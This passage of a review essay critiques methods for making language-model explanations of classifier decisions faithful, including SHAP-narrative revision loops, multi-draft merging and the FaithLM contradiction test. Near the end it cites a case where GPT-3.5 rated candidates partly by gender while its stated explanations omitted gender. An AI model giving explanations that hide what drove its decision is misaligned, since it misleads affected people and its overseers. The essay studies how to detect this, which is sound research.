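All 15 scores improved. Single and staged prompting used the same language model, SHAP tables and narrative instructions, so the comparison is good evidence that checking and revising makes narratives more faithful. The gains were largest for the models that began with the most errors. GPT-5's first drafts already had 93% rank accuracy, and two revisions added only 2 points.

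But the single prompt allowed only one attempt, while the loop could rewrite a text twice. He and Martens did not ask the models to reread their drafts against the table and correct them without an error report. That control would have shown how much of the gain came from the evaluator and how much from rereading and revising.

The stopping rule could also raise the scores a little. A narrative leaves the loop as soon as it passes, while one that fails goes back for another check, so a flawed narrative has several chances to pass if the evaluator sometimes overlooks an error. This matters most for Llama, whose rank accuracy for the same starting texts varied between 84.7% and 87.5% over five runs, while Claude's stayed at 90.5%.

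The whole process is cheap. Running all five designs on the 100 narratives cost €10.70 with Claude and 4 cents with Llama.

### Smoother text, worse rankings

The coherence agent reads only the narrative, without the SHAP table. It may suggest changing, inserting, deleting or moving text, and it must give a reason. Some of its advice is useful. One narrative claimed that the most influential factor had "slightly" raised a student's chances, and the agent proposed deleting that word. In another, "however" joined two factors that both lowered the prediction, and the agent suggested "in addition" instead.

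Other suggestions made the text less faithful. In a narrative about a credit decision, a negative factor came between two positive ones because its SHAP value ranked it there. The agent recommended moving it after all the positive factors to improve the flow, but this meant the sentences no longer followed the order of importance. He and Martens add that the agent may even suggest reversing a feature's direction to match common sense, which would bring back the errors the evaluator had removed.

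With Claude, the two designs that included the coherence agent ended with 28 and 25 unfaithful narratives, almost as many as at the start. Across the five language models and two designs, rank accuracy fell in nine of ten combinations and stayed the same in the other, while sign accuracy usually rose. Mistral's rank accuracy fell from 90% to 75% with the language-model critic.

Part of the loss may come from a difference in procedure. Without the coherence agent, revision stopped once the evaluator found no errors in a narrative, but with it, every narrative went through both revisions, including the 70 or so that were already faithful. Each revision could introduce a new mistake. Running the critics without early stopping would have separated this effect from that of the agent's advice.

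He and Martens's conclusion that improving coherence inevitably harms faithfulness seems too strong. A narrative can group the positive factors together and still state which one is most important. The system could also keep a coherence edit only if the evaluator found no new errors, or give the agent the SHAP table. In the design with the language-model critic, 20 of Claude's narratives were unfaithful after one revision and 28 after two, so keeping the more faithful version of each text would have avoided the increase.

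The improvement in clarity is also much less certain than the loss in ranking. The two researchers inspected a sample of Claude's output and judged that the wording had improved. They did not ask readers to compare texts written with and without the agent, or test whether the agent made the texts easier to understand.

The designs without the agent have the same gap. A simple program could insert each feature's name, value and direction into a fixed sentence, in order of importance, and score 100% on all three measures. The reason to use a language model instead is that its text should be easier to read or more helpful. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both lay users and experts preferred narratives to raw SHAP output, but that doesn't show that they would prefer a language model's narrative to a program's plain sentences.

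### The same extraction corrects and scores the text

The error reports and the final accuracy both come from the evaluator's extraction. If the evaluator reads a wrong sign as right, the narrator receives no correction and the sign is scored as correct. Since the narrator and evaluator were the same language model in the main experiment, they may also misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way.

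He and Martens studied cases in which the evaluator reported an error that wasn't there, but not cases in which it missed one. They considered it impractical to read all the narratives that had passed, and relied on the earlier validation by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which GPT-4o flagged all 60 narratives written from tables with shuffled SHAP values. Shuffling usually creates several errors in one narrative, and GPT-4o had to find only one to flag it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an evaluator would miss a single subtle error, the kind most likely to remain after two revisions.

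Van den Bulck and colleagues took more care on this point. Their extraction model came from a different company than the models that wrote the letters, and they checked 100 of its extractions by hand, finding no mistakes in 94. Similarly, He and Martens could have had DeepSeek score Claude's final texts, or could have read a random sample of the passing narratives themselves.

The three scores also don't account for the reasons a narrative gives for each effect. One of the football narratives reports 22 fouls and adds that they probably reflected a lack of discipline that disrupted the team's rhythm. The classifier's only information about the fouls was their number, but a reader could easily take indiscipline as part of its reasoning. A narrative can contain any number of such claims and still count as fully faithful.

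Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to measure whether these added reasons were sensible. They used perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a lower probability to a sequence of words. When they rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42. It did not rise consistently for the reasons that models had generated to fit falsified tables, probably because the models had made them sound plausible. In a pilot, He and Martens found the measure uninformative and dropped it.

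### Agreement with SHAP and agreement with the model

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the SHAP table is faithful to the classifier, as do He and Martens. The loop can't test that assumption, because the evaluator compares the text only with the table.

A language model's narrative can mislead a reader even when the table it describes is accurate. Ruth's SHAP values, for example, don't show how much a pay rise would help her.

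The same question applies to the student without family support. A reader of a faithful narrative would learn that the lack of support had raised the predicted chance of passing, and would naturally conclude that support would have lowered it. He and Martens had the classifier, so they could have tested this by changing that entry in the student's record and running the classifier again. If the predicted chance had stayed the same or risen, the narrative would have misled the reader about the classifier even though it matched the SHAP table.

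## Merging drafts, and testing explanations by contradiction

With a SHAP table, a program can give a language model an exact list of the features in its narrative that have the wrong rank, sign or value. Errors are harder to find when no such table exists, but two methods revise finished explanations without a correct answer for each sentence. In one, a second language model merges several drafts. In the other, a language model contradicts the explanation, and a program records whether the model being explained changes its answer.

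### Three drafts of one counterfactual

The merging method, Multi-Narrative Refinement, comes from *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*. DiCE first generates a counterfactual for a person. A small language model then writes three explanations from the original record, the changed record and a description of the dataset, each time without access to its earlier attempts. A second model, the refiner, receives both records and all three drafts. It is prompted to resolve contradictions in favour of the statements best supported by the records and the dataset description. Fredes and Vitrià's merging prompt, by contrast, left out the records.

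The worked example is a 33-year-old man from the Adult dataset who is divorced and white and has a blue-collar job. The classifier predicts that he earns $50,000 or less. In the counterfactual, he is married, has a white-collar job and belongs to the race category "Other", and the classifier predicts that he earns more than $50,000.

| Text | Causes it gives |
|---|---|
| Draft 1 | Marital status, occupation and race |
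| Draft 2 | Occupation above all, then marriage, with a less direct effect of race |
| Draft 3 | Older age, marriage and a white-collar job |
| Refiner's reasoning | Occupation first, then marriage, with race secondary or unclear |

The refiner checked the drafts against the two records, found that the man was 33 in both, and rejected the claim about age. It could make this correction because the records were in its prompt.

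Its ranking of the other causes has much weaker support. All three features changed at once, so this counterfactual can't show which of them changed the prediction. The refiner put occupation first because white-collar jobs usually pay more, but that isn't evidence about the classifier. It speculated that the race category "Other" might include groups with higher average incomes. It also suggested that marriage and a white-collar job might have a stronger effect together. The researchers present this as deeper reasoning about how features interact, but nothing in the two records supports it.

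A program could have determined exactly which of the changed features the classifier used by following both records through it. The classifier is a decision tree four levels deep, so it applies at most four tests to any record. If race was one of the features used, the merged explanation played down something the man would probably want to know.

Merging works best when the drafts make different mistakes. If each draft has a 20% chance of containing a particular error, and the errors are independent, at least two of the three will contain it only about 10% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because all three drafts come from the same model and the same prompt. If the model is biased toward naming an office job as the most important factor, it will probably do so in every draft, and the refiner will have no disagreement to resolve.

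### Separating merging from training

The researchers trained both small models by knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. They trained the drafters on explanations written by the larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the refiners on its merged versions of the smallest drafter's drafts. They tried four small models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in both roles, using the Adult dataset and the Titanic dataset on passenger survival.

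Each model fills in a form alongside its explanation, stating the values before and after the change. The main score is the share of forms with every feature correct. The other two are the average share of correct features and the share of forms with the right predictions. As in Giorgi and colleagues' work on networks, the scores cover the form but not the prose. Because the values are already in the prompt, the scores mostly measure how accurately the model copies them.

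The table gives the main score for models after training. "Same model" means the drafter and refiner started as the same model and were then trained separately for the two tasks.

| Drafter | Adult, one draft | Adult, same model merges | Adult, Qwen 3B merges | Titanic, one draft | Titanic, same model merges | Titanic, Qwen 3B merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.5% | 79.0% | 98.0% | 74.0% | 24.3% | 78.0% |
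| DeepSeek 1.5B | 94.5% | 88.5% | 97.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 62.5% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 85.5% | 71.5% | 97.0% | 28.0% | – | 77.5% |

The researchers emphasise the top row, where Qwen 3B raises the smallest drafter's score on Adult from 48.5% to 98%. But Qwen 3B scored 98.8% on its own with a single draft, so the improvement could come entirely from using a better model for the last step.

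Comparing each model's single draft with its own merged version is a fairer test, though the difference in training still complicates it. Merging raised the score in four of these seven cases and lowered it in three. It beat the single draft in 17 of 31 combinations of drafter, refiner and dataset, so the paper's conclusion that refinement "consistently amplifies performance" is too strong.

Qwen 3B is the exception, because it improved on the single draft in all eight of its combinations. Its result on Titanic is the best evidence that merging itself can help, as the score rose from 62.5% with one draft to 73.7% with three of its own drafts merged. On Adult, it had almost no room to improve.

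Training made a much larger difference. Before training, DeepSeek 7B scored 23% on Adult and 28% on Titanic, and no other drafter scored above 5% on either dataset. The trained Qwen 3B drafter got 98.8% of forms right on Adult by itself, but only 8.5% when an untrained Qwen 3B refiner merged its drafts. Scores this low probably include many cases where the model didn't produce a usable form, so they don't show that its explanations were equally bad.

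The larger model scored 86.5% on Adult and 59% on Titanic from a single prompt, with no further training. The researchers did not score it on merging three of its own drafts, so the results don't show whether merging helps a capable model that has not been trained for the task. Most people would use the method with a model like that.

Fifteen people also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on five questions about clarity. For overall clarity and coherence, the smallest model's single draft averaged 3.0, while the version merged by Qwen 3B and the larger model's single-prompt explanation both averaged 4.4. The raters did not score an unmerged draft from Qwen 3B, so the ratings can't separate the effect of merging from the effect of changing the model either.

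On Adult, the pipeline used 62% less energy per explanation than the larger model and took 12 seconds instead of 20. Using Qwen 3B alone would presumably take even less energy and time, because the pipeline runs that model only after another model has written three drafts.

### Contradicting the reason for an answer

Merging compares an explanation with other explanations, whereas *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) compares it with the behaviour of the model being explained. The method is based on the idea that contradicting a faithful explanation should change the model's answer.

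One example is a multiple-choice question about where to put coins if you want to bring them with you. The choices include a desk, a wishing well and a purse, and the target model, the one being explained, picks the purse. A second language model, the explainer, receives the question and the answer and writes that people carry purses with them and that purses have compartments for small items. It then writes an opposite statement, that a purse is a bad place for coins because "purses are designed for other items, not coins". The target model answers the question again with this statement as a hint.

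The score for one explanation is:

S(E) = 1 if f(X, ¬E) ≠ f(X), and 0 otherwise

f is the target model, X is the question, E is the explanation and ¬E is its opposite. If the target model switches from the purse to the desk when given ¬E, the explanation scores 1. If it still picks the purse, the explanation scores 0, and the method treats it as unfaithful. The average score over many questions is the share of answers that change when the explanations are contradicted, so 60 changed answers out of 100 give an average of 0.6.

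Based on a theoretical analysis, Chuang and colleagues call the score a "sound and discriminative estimator of faithfulness", which roughly means that it measures the right thing and separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Their argument depends on defining an explanation as faithful if contradicting its content shifts the prediction. Under that definition, counting changed answers is the obvious way to estimate faithfulness. Using a changed answer to infer what drove the original one requires further assumptions about how the target model responds to hints.

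### Revising the explanation and the prompt

The score guides two loops. In the first, which runs for 20 rounds, the explainer receives its earlier explanations with their scores and tries to write a better one. In one sample prompt, a model had answered "farmland" when asked where apple trees are plentiful. An explanation that only said apple trees are likely to be abundant there had scored 0, while one that said the trees need open space and fertile soil had scored 1.

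The feedback is less informative than an error report about a SHAP table, because a score of 0 doesn't show which part of the explanation failed. The explainer's prompt also describes the scores as measuring how relevant an explanation is to the question and answer, not whether its opposite changed the target's answer. Still, each round adds new evidence about the target model, which merging drafts does not.

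The second loop revises the prompt that asks for explanations. It averages the scores of explanations from a sample of questions, and the explainer then proposes a prompt meant to score higher. In the printed example, a prompt that simply asked for objective explanations of the model's answers had scored 0.21, while one that asked for a concise explanation of only the key reasoning or assumptions behind the specific answer had scored 0.53.

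Chuang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: 500 common-sense questions from ECQA, 300 reading-comprehension questions from TriviaQA and 500 cause-and-effect questions from COPA. The target models were Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, two small open models from 2023, and the explainers were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. One baseline used a single prompt to ask for an explanation, and the other took the model's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation.

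After 20 rounds, the revised explanations scored higher than both baselines on all three datasets. The researchers show these gains as curves but give exact scores for a further test on medical questions, where the revised explanations scored 0.96, compared with 0.70 for explanations from a single prompt and 0.47 for step-by-step reasoning.

The revised prompts also scored higher than the original hand-written one, with or without the first loop. They worked on related datasets too. A prompt developed on ECQA did better than a hand-written one on Social-IQA, another set of common-sense questions. This is practical because once the loop has found a good prompt, each new explanation takes only one request. These results also mean that some of the gap between FaithLM and its baselines may come from the wording of the single prompt, which anyone could improve.

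However, the loop had many more attempts than the baselines. Suppose that contradicting an explanation changes the answer 30% of the time, whatever the explanation says. If the attempts are independent, 99.9% of questions will have at least one explanation out of 20 that scores 1. A baseline that wrote 20 explanations from a single prompt and kept the highest-scoring one would show whether revision adds anything.

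Chance can also raise the score. The target models ran at a temperature of 0.7 on ECQA and COPA and 0.5 on TriviaQA, so a model might change its answer on a second run even without a hint. Asking each question again without a hint would show how often this happens.

Chuang and colleagues also compared the explanations with human-written ones for the ECQA questions. GPT-3.5 and two smaller classifiers classified the revised explanations as similar to the human ones more often than they did the baselines' explanations. But this comparison measures plausibility, for the same reason that overlap with human annotations does. The prompt for GPT-3.5 also mistakenly defined two of its three labels identically, as "irrelevant contents".

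### Reasons and hints

The main difficulty is that a model may change its answer because it is following the hint. The hint about the purse denies that purses have compartments, but it also describes a purse as a bad place for coins, which amounts to telling the model that its answer is wrong. A model that then picks the desk may be following that advice, regardless of why it first chose the purse.

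In another printed example, the question is what a child felt after testing electricity, and the target model wrongly chose "cause fire". The explanation is that the model associated testing electricity with starting a fire and didn't understand that touching it can cause a shock. The opposite, used as a hint, is that the model correctly understood that direct contact can cause a shock rather than a fire. This hint contains the right answer. If the target model switches to "shock", the explanation scores 1, but almost any explanation would have scored 1 with the same hint.

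Other experiments leave little doubt that hints alone can change answers. In a study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model often followed a user's wrong suggestion, even though the suggestion contradicted none of the model's stated reasons.

Suppose half of all explanations name the real reason for an answer. Contradicting a real reason changes the answer 90% of the time, and contradicting a false one changes it 60% of the time because the model tends to follow the contradicting statement. Out of 100 explanations, 45 faithful and 30 unfaithful ones will score 1, so 40% of those that pass are unfaithful. Faithful explanations still score higher on average, but a high score is weak evidence that any one explanation is faithful. A loop that searches for high scores may also learn to write explanations whose opposites are persuasive hints.

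The score can also be too low. If a model has firmly learned that people keep coins in purses, its answer may not change when a hint denies this, even if that fact was the real reason for the answer. More capable models may ignore such hints more often, and their explanations would then score lower without being less faithful. An answer can also have two reasons, each sufficient on its own, as in the public housing case. Contradicting one reason would leave the answer unchanged, so the method would reject a true explanation.

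The hint also has to actually contradict the explanation. Chuang and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 instances with the two smaller classifiers, which recognised at most 86% of the hints as opposites on ECQA and 82% on COPA. The classifiers' mistakes may explain part of the shortfall. But an explanation that gives several reasons has no single opposite, and the instruction to write one doesn't specify whether to deny one reason or all of them.

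Better controls could help show whether a model changed its answer because its reason was contradicted or because it simply obeyed the hint. The most useful control would compare a hint stating the opposite of the explanation with one that rejects the same answer for an unrelated reason. If both hints changed the answer equally often, the explanation would deserve no credit. *ICE* (2026) applies a similar principle to explanations that score the words in a text, by comparing them with matched random ones. In a third of its settings, the real explanations did worse than the random ones. The results also differed by as much as 44 percentage points depending on how the researchers altered the text, so testing with only one kind of hint may also mislead.

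In 2025, Zaman and Srivastava edited models to have Berlin or London as the capital of France. These models would provide an even more direct test, because the reason for the answer is known. A hint that Berlin is not the capital should change the Berlin model's answer about Paris much more often than the London model's. If it changed both equally often, the score would be measuring how readily the models follow hints.

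Even with these controls, the evidence would come from the model's behavior rather than its internal computations. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), point out that the process behind a language model's answer is usually unknown, so researchers commonly infer faithfulness from how the model's predictions change with the input. Sun reports the objection that such tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they don't check whether the same internal computations produce the answer and the explanation. She adds that revising explanations to improve a substitute measure doesn't guarantee that they match those computations more closely.

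The revised explanations should at least do well on a test that the loop did not use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In the purse example, an observer could try to predict where the model would put coins that were going to stay at home, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation would get credit only if the predictions improved. The target model would get no hint that its first answer was wrong, so it couldn't raise the score by obeying one.

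### Shared errors and missing causes

Merging drafts and testing explanations by contradiction can correct different mistakes. A refiner can remove the false claim about age because two drafts don't contain it and the records disprove it. It can also restore a cause that one draft left out, such as race in the third draft. But when all the drafts wrongly put occupation first, their agreement makes that ranking look more certain.

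Testing by contradiction can in principle expose an error that every draft shares, because the score depends on the target model's answer. If 20 drafts all gave the same false reason and denying it never changed the answer, all 20 would score 0. The test wouldn't work on the decision tree that predicts incomes, because a tree can't process a hint. Researchers would have to change only the man's occupation and run the tree again, which would be better evidence than contradiction.

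Neither method reliably finds a cause that no draft mentions. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?* describes a case in which GPT-3.5 rated female candidates for nursing jobs higher than male ones, even when researchers swapped the genders. Its explanations mentioned only age, skills and traits. Contradicting the claim about skills might change a rating, since skills could matter too, and the explanation would then pass the test without mentioning gender. Merging three drafts that all left out gender would not help either, because the refiner would have no mention of gender to draw on.

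Finding such a cause requires changing the input rather than the explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses a test that inserts a word into a text and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions it. In one example, a model was 99.8% confident that the first of two sentences neither implied nor contradicted the second. Adding "grayish" made it 93.8% confident that the first implied the second, but its explanation didn't mention the word. An explanation that listed every word would never miss one, so the test also checks whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words change the prediction.

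Leaving out a cause doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint. GPT-3.5 may have used the candidates' skills, and if so, its explanation was incomplete but not invented. The missing cause would still matter most to a man who didn't get the job. A revision loop could look for it by swapping the gender in his application and, if the rating changed, telling the explainer to mention gender.
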